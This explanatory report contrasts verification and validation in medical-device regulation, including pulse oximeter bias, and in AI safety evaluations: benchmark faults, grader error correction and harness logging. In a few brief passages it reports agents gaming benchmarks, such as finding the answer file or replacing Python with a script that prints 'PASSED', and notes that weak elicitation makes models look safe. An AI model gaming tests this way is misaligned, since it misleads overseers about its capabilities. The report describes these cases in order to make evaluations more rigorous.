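# Verification and validation in AI safety evaluations: what a passing result establishes

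## What do verification and validation mean for a medical device?

Verification and validation are two checks that engineers make on a product before they release it. Verification compares the product with its written requirements, while validation compares it with the needs of the people who will use it, in the place where they will use it. A product can pass either check and fail the other, though many people treat the two words as synonyms. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because developers now decide whether to release a model partly on the results of safety evaluations, which are tests for harmful behaviour or dangerous capability. When a model passes one, we can ask whether the testers ran the test as written and whether a pass has much to do with harm in the world. Medical-device engineers have worked with a similar pair of questions for decades, and their regulators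 have written down definitions of both terms.

### From a need to a device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its design controls, the rules on how a manufacturer must manage the design of a device, took effect in 1997, partly because of recalls. According to Tartal's *Design Controls*, a set of FDA training slides, adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of the voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989.

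The process starts with a user need, which is usually vague. Tartal's example is "portable". Nobody can measure "portable", so the manufacturer turns it into a design input, a physical or performance requirement that engineers can design to. *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a later set of slides by Tartal, gives the full example. The team first sets the weight at 3 lb ± 1 kg, then corrects the mixed units to 3 lb ± 1 lb. The engineers then produce the design output, which includes the device and the documents for making it. The device weighs 3.2 lb on a calibrated scale. At a review, the team realises that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will carry the device at sea with their other equipment, so it adds an input requiring the device to fit in a standard emergency bag.

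In this teaching example, the team verifies the design by packing sample bags and confirming that the device (3 by 2 by 1 inches) fits and adds between 2 and 4 lb. To validate the design, the team puts production units in bags that Coast Guard personnel use at several locations and collects their reports. The personnel rate the weight as negligible and the device's presence in the bag as necessary and important.

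Real designs go through many rounds of input and output. In FDA's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997), the first outputs are high-level specifications. Once engineers have verified these specifications against the design input, the specifications become the input to the next step, and so on until the device is finished. Verification therefore happens at every step, while validation checks the finished device against the user needs that the design started from.

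### The definitions, and what validation demanded

Until February 2026, the legal definitions were in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 820.3 Definitions* (2020). Verification meant confirming, by examining the product and providing objective evidence, that it had met its "specified requirements". Validation meant confirming, in the same way, that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". Design validation was defined more specifically as establishing that the device's specifications conform with user needs and intended uses. It therefore tests, among other things, the specification that verification uses as its standard.

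The same section also defined process validation as evidence that a process consistently produces a product meeting its predetermined specifications. That looks much more like verification. The two terms have never been perfectly distinct, so readers of device documents can learn more from which things the manufacturer compared than from the label.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 820.30 Design controls* (2011) set out the duties. Paragraph (f), on verification, required the manufacturer to confirm that design output met design input, and to record the method, the date and the people who did the work. Paragraph (g), on validation, required the manufacturer to validate the design under defined operating conditions, using initial production units, lots or batches, or their equivalents, and to test those units under actual or simulated use. Validation also had to include software validation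 and risk analysis where appropriate.

FDA explained in 1997 that it wanted production units tested because some manufacturers had let their best assembly workers or skilled technicians build the test articles, which can hide problems in the manufacturing process. Some packaging materials have also caused electrostatic failures in electronic devices, which nobody will discover if the test engineer carries the unit to the test site in a briefcase. A manufacturer could use something other than a production unit if it justified the equivalence, but *Design Controls* (Vernon, 2020), a set of slides by an FDA investigator, describes this as "not easy!"

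The phrase "actual or simulated use" was more permissive. It allowed simulations, so it mattered a great deal how closely a simulation resembled real use, including who took part. Vernon advises that the people in the study should roughly match the intended users. FDA describes a small firm that made a simple mistake here. The firm showed a new design to the surgeons on its advisory board, who thought it was terrific. Nurses were the main users, but the firm consulted none until two operating-room nurses saw the design at the final design review. They disliked some of the features, and the firm ended up changing the design late and at some expense.

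Vernon also counted the citations FDA investigators issued in fiscal 2019 inspections, and found 51 for design validation and 37 for design verification. The most common problem cited within validation, with 11 citations, concerned user needs and intended uses. These counts have no denominator, so they show where inspectors find fault but not how often manufacturers err.

### The 2026 rule

Since 2 February 2026, the US rule has incorporated ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, and the vocabulary in clause 3 of ISO 9000:2015. The eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), the online text of the rule, lists the old § 820.30 as reserved, with no text, and requires manufacturers to follow clause 7.3 of ISO 13485 when they design a device.

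The definitions of the two terms changed mostly in wording. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) adopted ISO 9000's definition of verification. FDA decided against separate definitions of design validation and process validation because it considered them already covered by "validation" and other terms in the standards. Electropedia's *validation* (2024), a vocabulary entry based on ISO 9000, defines the word as confirmation, from objective evidence, that a product has met the requirements for a specific intended use or application. The new wording omits "consistently" and the explicit statement that design validation tests the specifications against users' needs.

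Despite those omissions, FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, a page of questions and answers, describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar. Tartal explains that under the new rule a manufacturer must still finish validation before release and carry it out on "representative product". The Electropedia entry still allows use conditions to be real or simulated. If the standards body revises ISO 13485, the US rule will stay the same until FDA amends it.

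### The same words elsewhere

Software engineers often learn the distinction from Barry Boehm, who in 1984 described verification as checking whether the team is building the product right, and validation as checking whether it is building the right product.

Clinical laboratories use the words differently. For them, validation means establishing how a test performs, and for a commercial test this happens before a regulator approves it. A hospital laboratory that adopts the approved test only verifies it, by checking that the established accuracy, precision and range of results also hold in its own laboratory. A laboratory that develops its own test has to validate it, because no one else has established how it performs.

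The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute recommends at least 120 patient samples to establish a reference range, the span of results to expect in healthy people. To verify a published range, a laboratory needs only 40, from 20 healthy men and 20 healthy women, and it can adopt the range if 95% of the results fall inside. Verification in this sense means repeating someone else's measurements locally, and it doesn't show whether the test benefits patients. From here on, "verification" and "validation" have the meanings device engineers give them.

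### The pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip, shines light through it and estimates the oxygen saturation of the blood. Clinicians commonly adjust a patient's oxygen supply based on its reading. The more exact method is to draw blood from an artery and measure its saturation directly with a co-oximeter.

The accuracy test for manufacturers is in FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013). Ten or more healthy volunteers breathe gas mixtures with varying amounts of oxygen while the investigators collect at least 200 paired readings, one from the oximeter and one from arterial blood. The investigators then work out the root mean square difference:

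A_rms = √( Σ (SpO₂ − SaO₂)² / n )

Here SpO₂ is the oximeter's reading, SaO₂ is the value from the blood sample and n is the number of pairs. From 70% to 100% saturation, the typical limit is 3.0 percentage points for an ordinary clip or wrap sensor and 3.5 for ear clips and reflectance sensors. The volunteers should have a range of skin pigmentation, and at least two of them or 15% of the group, whichever is larger, should be "darkly pigmented".

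Under the definitions in FDA's own former rule, this test is closer to verification than validation, because the manufacturer compares readings from healthy people in a laboratory with a stated number. FDA nevertheless says the test is used to "validate" the accuracy specification. For sensors meant for newborns, the agency recommended accuracy tests on adults but conceded that studies in newborns are more representative of the intended use.

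The formula does not separate one group of volunteers from another. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten volunteers, two of them with dark skin, each contribute the same number of readings. If the error is 2.0 points among the other eight, it can reach 5.3 points among the two with dark skin, and the pooled figure is still √(0.8 × 2.0² + 0.2 × 5.3²) = 2.97, inside the limit. The limit alone would not catch such a device, but a careful reviewer might well, since FDA also wants error plots for each volunteer.

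A 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues compared hospital patients' oximeter readings with arterial measurements made within ten minutes of them. Among pairs in which the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, they counted how often the arterial value was below 88%. They call this occult hypoxemia, meaning low oxygen that the oximeter has missed. At the University of Michigan Hospital, it occurred in 88 of 749 measurements in Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 in White patients (3.6%). In older data from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Adjusting the Michigan data for age, sex and a score of cardiovascular illness barely changed the result.

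Sjoding and colleagues did not test the oximeters in a laboratory, so their data cannot show that each one met its accuracy limit. We can only infer that the devices generally did, from what manufacturers have to submit before they can sell them. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one maker's devices, also objects that Sjoding and colleagues pooled several manufacturers, and so made a claim about pulse oximetry in general without regard to model or sensor. That is a fair point about which devices are to blame, but it offers less reassurance to a patient, who gets whichever oximeter the hospital bought. According to the same paper, Bickler and colleagues had already reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high in healthy dark-skinned volunteers, eight years before FDA settled on a minimum of two such volunteers.

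The medical consequences are less certain than the misreadings. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* finds that occult hypoxemia is likely more common among Black patients than White patients, but that the evidence on how this affects their treatment is only suggestive.

FDA has moved slowly. Its page *Pulse Oximeters* lists a safety warning in 2021, two studies and an expert panel in 2022, a discussion paper in 2023 and another panel in 2024. In January 2025, FDA published non-binding draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. MedTech Dive reported that manufacturers would enrol more people in their clinical studies under the draft. According to Healio (2025), they would also assess skin tone both by eye, for instance against a colour scale, and by an objective calculation, and a device that performed comparably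 across skin tones would carry a label saying so. The draft was still not final in October 2026, when FDA put it among its second-tier priorities for the coming fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The remedy is to improve the specification by adding a requirement based on evidence from use. An ordinary verification test may then catch the fault.

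### Why neither check implies the other

Verification takes the specification as given, so it cannot reveal what the specification leaves out. FDA gives a simpler example than the oximeter. An architect may call for a fire alarm within 50 metres of every point in a building. An inspector can confirm with a tape measure that the alarms are there, but this does not show that everyone can hear them.

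The reverse case, in which a device fails verification but satisfies its users, gets less attention. Suppose the Coast Guard crews had tried a device that weighed 4.5 lb, half a pound over the limit, and had found it no trouble at all. The sensible response might be to relax the limit. But users' satisfaction is much weaker evidence when a requirement protects against rare events. People can live comfortably for years under a roof that is too weak for its specified wind loading. In the building example, FDA expects engineers to validate the roof by analysis linked to building codes, "subject to possible confirmation during a subsequent severe storm". Until such a storm, engineers can learn very little about the roof from ordinary use, so they have to rely on the written requirement.

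FDA's guidance describes design validation as encompassing verification in a procedural sense. The manufacturer verifies first, and its validation includes a check that the verification is complete. A company that follows this procedure will have both kinds of evidence, but it cannot derive one from the other.

### The parts of an AI safety evaluation

An AI safety evaluation starts with a set of tasks, for example 500 requests for help with serious crimes. Testers give these to a model, which is the trained network alone, or to a system, which is the network plus the instructions, filters and tools that surround it in use. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides which outputs count as failures. The testers use those decisions to calculate a score, such as harmful help in 2% of cases, and compare it with a threshold, such as 5%. A score on the acceptable side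 of the threshold is a pass. The evaluation's specification consists of the tasks, the scoring rule, the test conditions and the threshold.

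## What is verified and what is validated when the subject is an AI safety evaluation?

Suppose a developer wants to release a consumer chatbot and worries about how it will answer people who are thinking of harming themselves. Its testers write 1,000 requests related to self-harm. They send each request to the model as a single message, with no earlier conversation, and an automated grader marks every answer as harmful or not. The model passes if the grader marks at most 1% of the answers harmful. It marks 8 answers harmful, or 0.8%, so the model passes. But people will use the finished chatbot in long conversations.

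The example is invented, but many real evaluations resemble it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks (reusable sets of test tasks with a scoring method). Of these, 68% rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges with the model. In 79%, the main or only measure is a proportion based on a binary label, such as harmful or harmless.

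If the developer announces a "validated safety evaluation", the phrase could mean either that the testers checked the evaluation or that they used it to check the model. Pulse oximeters raise the same ambiguity. A manufacturer uses FDA's accuracy test to check an oximeter, but we can also check the test itself, and the hospital data on Black patients gave reason to doubt it.

### Four questions

An evaluation is a measuring instrument, and the model or system is the thing it measures. Testers can verify or validate either one.

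| | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| **The evaluation** | Did the testers build and run it as its specification requires? | Can people rely on its result to judge harm in the intended use? |
| **The model or system** | Does it meet its written requirements? | Does it meet the needs of its users in the intended use? |

To verify an evaluation, testers need records of what they ran and a check on the grader's decisions. To validate it, they need evidence from outside the evaluation, such as a comparison between several models' scores and the harm those models do in real conversations. Verifying a model requires a score and a threshold. Validating a system requires evidence from people using it, or from a convincing simulation of their use.

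The two rows are easy to confuse because one document often holds the requirements for both. In the self-harm example, the specification requires the testers to send 1,000 single messages and use a particular grader. It also sets the 1% limit, which applies to the model. A score of 0.8% shows that the model met the limit only if the testers followed the specification. Suppose a script crashed after 500 requests and the 500 missing answers were recorded as harmless. The 8 flagged answers would then be 1.6% of the model's actual answers, and the model would have passed when it should have failed.

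### Checking the instrument

People who study measurement routinely verify and validate tests. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.44 verification*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, lists measurement procedures and measuring systems among the things that people can verify. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.45 validation* gives the example of a procedure that laboratories ordinarily use to measure nitrogen in water, and may also validate for measuring nitrogen in human serum. The procedure stays the same, but the laboratory needs new evidence because the use is new. Similarly, good evidence that the self-harm evaluation works for single messages would not be enough to show that it works for long conversations.

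JCGM defines validation as verification in which the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use, so every validation is also a verification, though not the other way round. Under device engineers' definitions, a device can be validated without being verified, since it can satisfy its users while missing a written limit. JCGM's definition is attractive for evaluations because the result of a carelessly run evaluation is not a sound basis for judging harm, however good the design.

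Digital medicine offers a closer precedent. *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos et al., 2020) proposed three checks for tools that turn mobile sensor data into health measures, such as a daily step count. Engineers first verify the sensor against acceptance criteria set before the test, for example by putting an accelerometer on a bench that shakes with a known acceleration. Analytical validation then checks the algorithm that converts the sensor's data into a physiological measure. In clinical validation, researchers check whether the measure identifies or predicts a meaningful condition in a defined population, generally by studying patients with and without the condition.

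Goldsack and colleagues split validation in two because a tool can measure something accurately and still be of no clinical use. An AI evaluation can go wrong in the same way. A grader might agree perfectly with experts about which answers are harmful, yet the share of harmful answers to these 1,000 requests might be only weakly related to whether the chatbot's users come to harm.

The shaking bench is the weakest part of the analogy, because engineers know the bench's acceleration and nobody has an equivalent reference for harmfulness. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks, who described difficulty getting raters to agree on safety constructs, the properties that a benchmark is meant to measure. They were also unsure how to deal with threats to external validity, which is how far results carry over to other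 settings. Five interviews are too few to establish how common these problems are. But disagreement among raters makes it hard to write a scoring rule that anyone can verify, and threats to external validity are a problem for validation.

### The reference point matters more than the kind of test

Engineers distinguish verification from validation by what they check the product against. They verify it against the approved requirements and validate it against the concept of operations, a description of how people will use it. NASA's systems engineering guidance lists the same four methods for both: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. The choice of method, such as a benchmark or a user trial, therefore doesn't determine whether a check verifies or validates. NASA also notes that a team can save money by combining tests to do both at once.

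The self-harm evaluation is verification because the testers compare the model's score with a written limit. To validate the chatbot, the developer could run a trial in which real users hold long conversations with the shipped system and clinicians judge whether the answers met those users' needs. The same trial could also verify the chatbot if the written requirements said that at most 1 conversation in 1,000 may lead to a complaint and the developer counted the complaints. Having clinicians read the same transcripts for harms that no requirement mentioned would be validation.

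Simulations fall in between. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on the mental health of US adolescents, with prompts that include direct and indirect disclosures of a problem, role-play and multi-turn conversations. They ran it on the models available to users through ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and combined the failure rates with estimates of how many teenagers seek this kind of help from AI. This test is much closer to the intended use than 1,000 single messages. Simulated use can count towards validation, as it can for a medical device, but its weight here depends on how closely the simulated teenagers resemble real ones. Yu and colleagues describe their figures as estimates of possible exposure, not of clinical harm.

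It also matters whether the testers examined the model or the whole system. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that AI companies support, told the US government in comments that the safeguards in a deployed system often make it behave differently from the model alone, so it may need different tests. It added that some risks depend on context, so testers can evaluate them meaningfully only in the finished application. This view suits model developers, since it leaves some of the testing to the companies that build applications, but it is hard to dispute. A developer can verify a model against a written limit, but has to validate the whole system because users interact only with that.

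### How NIST uses the words

Those comments went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that has been trying to settle the vocabulary. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025) dates the outline's release to 29 July 2025.

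In the outline's table of terms, evaluation is the broadest term and covers any documented way of determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are types of evaluation with particular goals. Testing is one of many evaluation methods, and it requires the evaluator to follow a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. A user survey could therefore be an evaluation without being a test.

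NIST takes its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, as FDA does. Its example of verification is a software provider that wants confirmation that its AI system meets the client's specifications. For validation, the example is an organisation checking that an AI system it is buying meets its business needs. NIST adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowing the use case, the context and the organisation's specific requirements. This is awkward for developers of general-purpose models, who may not know any of these things.

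Both examples concern the AI system, so they belong in the bottom row of the table. For the top row, NIST planned to define two more terms, the "validity" and the "reliability" of a TEVV approach. The outline describes an organisation that wants to assess the security of a system but tests only the model. Its findings would not reflect the system's security, because they would leave out areas such as infrastructure. If the organisation ran the tests exactly as written, it would have verified its evaluation, but the evaluation would still be wrong for its purpose.

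*AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards and guidelines group, describes NIST as still working to turn its outlines and the feedback on them into text. In August 2026, NIST published a draft of a different document, AI 200-2, which gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments of AI systems. NIST's announcement of the draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), invited comments until 6 October. The first item on its list was the definitions and uses of the TEVV terms, so NIST was still seeking comments on what the terms should mean a year after the outline.

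*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) says that NIST's new draft framework has organisations decide what they need to know and then choose their measurements, rather than prescribing a list of tests that every AI system must pass. Marks, a technology risk consultant, has seen organisations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk, which in this report's terms is verification without validation.

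### Validation and validity

Validation is the process of investigating validity, which is how far the evidence supports a given interpretation of a result. According to de Gruijter and van der Kamp, who write about psychological and educational tests, validity belongs to the interpretation and use of the scores, not to the instrument.

The score of 0.8% could be taken to mean that the model rarely gives harmful answers to single messages like those in the test, or that the chatbot will rarely give harmful answers to distressed people in long conversations. If the testers ran the evaluation properly, they have decent evidence for the first interpretation and very little for the second. Anyone who calls the evaluation "valid" therefore needs to say which interpretation they mean.

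Some theorists disagree and treat validity as a property of the test itself, which is valid if it measures the attribute it is supposed to measure. This simpler idea may work well for a thermometer, but it works less well for safety evaluations, because a researcher may use a score to compare two models while a developer uses the same score to justify a release. The evidence could be good enough for the comparison but not for the release.

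Other writers on AI define these terms differently. Schwartz, in *Measuring What Matters*, compares validation to checking answers against an answer key and describes it as showing that a system operates within specified requirements, which a device engineer would call verification. Schwartz uses "validity" for the questions of which criteria are the right ones and whether the assessment can measure them.

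"Verification" also has several meanings. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) uses it to mean gathering evidence that an AI agent earned its score in a way that fits the claimed capability, for instance by solving the problem rather than finding the answer file. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), "verification support" is the help that a model's answer gives users who want to check it. None of the eleven benchmarks audited in that paper scored this kind of help. In computer science, formal verification means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, which NIST considers generally out of reach for large models.

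### The four questions for the self-harm evaluation

With the device engineers' meanings, the developer's position after the pass looks like this.

| Check | Question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the evaluation | Did the testers send all 1,000 requests as written, and did the grader follow the scoring rule? | None from the score. The testers need logs of the run and a sample of answers that people have graded again. |
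| Validate the evaluation | Does a low score on single messages indicate little harm in long conversations? | None. The testers need to compare scores with what happens in long conversations. |
| Verify the model | Did the grader mark at most 1% of the model's answers harmful? | Yes, 8 of 1,000, if the testers ran the evaluation as written. |
| Validate the chatbot | Do users, including those in distress, get answers that meet their needs? | None. The developer needs a trial or other evidence from use. |

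Even the "yes" is somewhat uncertain, because the grader may have missed harmful answers or flagged harmless ones, and another 1,000 requests would probably give a slightly different count.

The developer has a practical reason to work on the second row. A trial with distressed people is slow, ethically difficult and impractical to repeat for every new version of the model. If good evidence linked scores on the 1,000 requests to harm in long conversations, the developer could run the quick evaluation on each version and learn something about how the chatbot would treat its users. Without that evidence, the developer knows only how the model answered 1,000 single messages.

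## How is an evaluation checked against its own specification?

The developer in the self-harm example wrote down its tasks, grader, test conditions and 1% limit, so an outsider can check whether the testers kept to them. Many published evaluations of AI agents (systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a booking database) are harder to check because their designers never stated what the agent must or must not do.

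Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, looked for benchmarks from January 2022 to March 2026 that test the safety or security of agents. They narrowed 553 candidate papers to 80 benchmarks and sorted these by how precisely each states its requirements.

| What the benchmark states | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | The designers expect the agent to refuse to forge a passport, but never say so | 49 |
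| A goal with undefined terms | The agent must not fulfil "unsafe" requests | 19 |
| Checkable rules for the agent | An airline agent cannot help if the customer has already flown part of the trip | 5 |
| Checkable rules for a single task | The agent must ask permission before it clicks a particular button | 2 |
| Unclear | | 5 |

Only seven of the 80 benchmarks state requirements that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between these categories are a matter of judgement, but moving a few benchmarks between them would not change the overall result much.

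Designers can have a good reason not to tell the agent the rule. If they instructed it to refuse to forge passports, they would learn whether it follows that instruction, not what it does unprompted. But they could still write the rule down for the graders. Without a written rule, even an obvious mistake is hard to correct. In one task in CRMArenaPro, a benchmark for agents that handle customer records, the agent is supposed to refuse on privacy grounds to answer the question "Considering recent discussions, should this lead be considered qualified?" In another, it is supposed to answer the nearly identical question "After assessing recent discussions, should this lead be considered qualified?" At least one of these expected responses is presumably wrong, but no stated requirement settles which.

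### Can the tasks be solved, and are the labels right?

Testers can catch many faulty tasks by submitting a known correct solution, which should pass, and then submitting nothing, which should fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, gives credit for doing nothing. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and an agent succeeds at these if it leaves the database as it was. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, which was better than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

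Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into a checklist for two properties. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability in question, and outcome validity means that the grade is positive if and only if the agent solved the task. Despite these names, many of the items, such as confirming that the answer key is correct, are verification in the device engineers' sense. They applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

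A task can also have the opposite fault and reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 coding problems in the set, all of which had been screened by three experts each in 2024. The 138 were those that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The tests often required a detail that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. This percentage does not apply to the whole set, because the audit covered only problems that the model often failed. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, and the unaudited problems may include more.

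OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and classed 200 as broken, while panels of five engineers classed 249 as broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later repaired or removed 480 tasks. Their total is higher largely because they also counted faults in the grading setup and the test environment, which account for 247 of the 480.

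A benchmark can contain faulty tasks even if it was carefully reviewed before release. The designers of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line, had used human reviewers, AI-assisted audits and deliberate attempts to cheat. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, nevertheless found faults in 28 of the tasks. In 43% of the faulty tasks, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since its release. When they repaired the tasks and retested 19 agents, the largest gains exceeded 10 percentage points, but the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). Such faults are therefore less of a problem for ranking agents than for a safety evaluation with a pass threshold, where the result depends on the score itself.

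The direction in which a fault moves the score also matters. If testers are looking for a dangerous capability, such as hacking, a low score is a pass, so impossible tasks make a model look safer than it is. Zhu and colleagues found an error with the opposite effect in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in websites. For one kind of database attack, the grader gave credit whenever a certain command appeared in the log, even if the database had never run it. This overstated agents' success by 32.5 percentage points. A developer who relied on the score would have overestimated the risk, which is harmful but less dangerous than underestimating it.

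### Does the grader apply the scoring rule?

Testers check an automated grader by having people label a sample of the outputs it graded, then comparing the two sets of labels. The comparison gives the grader's sensitivity (also called recall), which is the share of harmful outputs it marks as harmful, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless outputs it marks as harmless.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with the majority verdict of three people on 596 outputs. One grader was a classifier trained for this job, and the others were small general-purpose models given short grading instructions. The human majority called about 45% of the outputs harmful. Gao's figures imply the specificities and reported rates in this table.

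| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Outputs it would report as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 99% | 3% |

Gao did not tune the instructions, and larger models with better instructions may well do better. But a tester who chose the last grader would have reported 3% of the outputs as harmful, when people judged nearly half of them harmful.

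A grader that does well on one set of outputs can also do badly on another. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs from four models under several kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four specialised safety graders did little better than chance on average. People labelled only outputs that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, so these were hard cases, and the result doesn't measure how much harm graders miss across all outputs. On some requests the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, which is evidence against settling doubtful cases by a vote among graders.

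Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of outputs could make a grader miss a larger share of the harmful ones, with an increase of up to 24 percentage points.

Human labels are an imperfect reference too. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 outputs, a sample deliberately chosen to include many on which automated graders disagreed. After the raters settled their differences, only 132 outputs had a clear label, and GPT-4o agreed with the raters on 103 of those. A scoring rule that allows only "harmful" and "harmless" requires a choice between the two for the other 108 outputs, where the raters declined to make one.

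### How can testers correct for the grader's mistakes?

If testers know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate how many outputs were really harmful. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. The rate that a grader reports is a mixture of harmful outputs it catches and harmless ones it flags by mistake:

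observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the self-harm example, the grader marked 0.8% of the answers harmful. Suppose its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 99.9%. The estimated true rate is then (0.008 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.007 / 0.599, or about 1.17%. This means roughly 12 of the 1,000 answers were harmful. The grader caught 7 of them, missed 5, and marked 1 harmless answer as harmful. The developer's 1% limit applies to answers the grader marks harmful, so the model still passes. If the limit applied to answers that are actually harmful, as it surely should, the model would fail.

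This result depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 99.5% instead of 99.9%, the estimate would fall to 0.5% and the model would pass again. Testers need human labels for many harmless answers to tell these two values apart, since even 1,000 would produce only about 1 false alarm at 99.9% and 5 at 99.5%. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the grader. If the testers had estimated the original two rates from 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful answers, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2% to 2.5%, which includes values both below and above the limit.

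The correction works worst for the least accurate graders, which need it most. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that errors grow as the formula's denominator shrinks. The denominator is 0.6 in the self-harm example but about 0.05 for the weakest grader in Gao's test, so for that grader the formula would magnify any error in the observed rate about 19 times.

The same paper warns against measuring a grader's error rates on one model's outputs and applying them to another's. Schwinn and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real danger. When they sent undisguised harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on one model's outputs to 58% on another's. The human-labelled sample should therefore come from the model under test.

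### Does the test software record what happened?

A score can be wrong even when the grader judges every output correctly, because other software collects and counts the results. Dan and colleagues found that one program for reading test results had dropped failures in 47 tasks, an error that lets bad work pass. In other tasks, the testing tool started as many as 128 parallel processes on small files, crashed and reported that no tests had run, which can cause good work to be rejected.

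The original software also graded each agent's work in the environment the agent had just used. A script could get full marks without changing any of the project's code by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Dan and colleagues now copy the agent's changes into a clean environment and grade them there. They also confirmed that the reference solution passes all 642 tasks in their revised set and that an empty submission fails all of them. Testers can check a safety evaluation in a similar way by planting a few answers they know to be harmful and confirming that the final count includes them.

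Official guidance on this is recent. NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing an evaluation, running it and reporting the results. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published a guide that builds on the draft. The network's *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators do small trial runs before the full one and log the model's inputs and outputs, the grader's decisions, the model and code versions, and all the settings. It also recommends reading transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and odd outputs. In a safety evaluation, evaluators should also read a sample of the passes,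 because a harmful answer that the software has scored wrongly will look like a pass.

### Did the model have a fair chance to show the capability?

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Capability elicitation means adjusting the instructions, time and tools until the model shows what it can do. This matters most when testers are looking for a dangerous capability, since a model they have accidentally handicapped will seem safe.

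Transcripts can reveal the problem, such as when a model misreads its instructions, refuses a task or runs out of time. On the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts had hit the time limit. They also compared harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. With GPT-5.4, one harness scored 20 percentage points above another under the standard limit, and the gap closed when the agents had more time. With a smaller version of the model, a 30-point gap shrank to 5 points. The time limit is part of the specification, so a team could follow the specification exactly and still learn more about an agent's speed than its ability.

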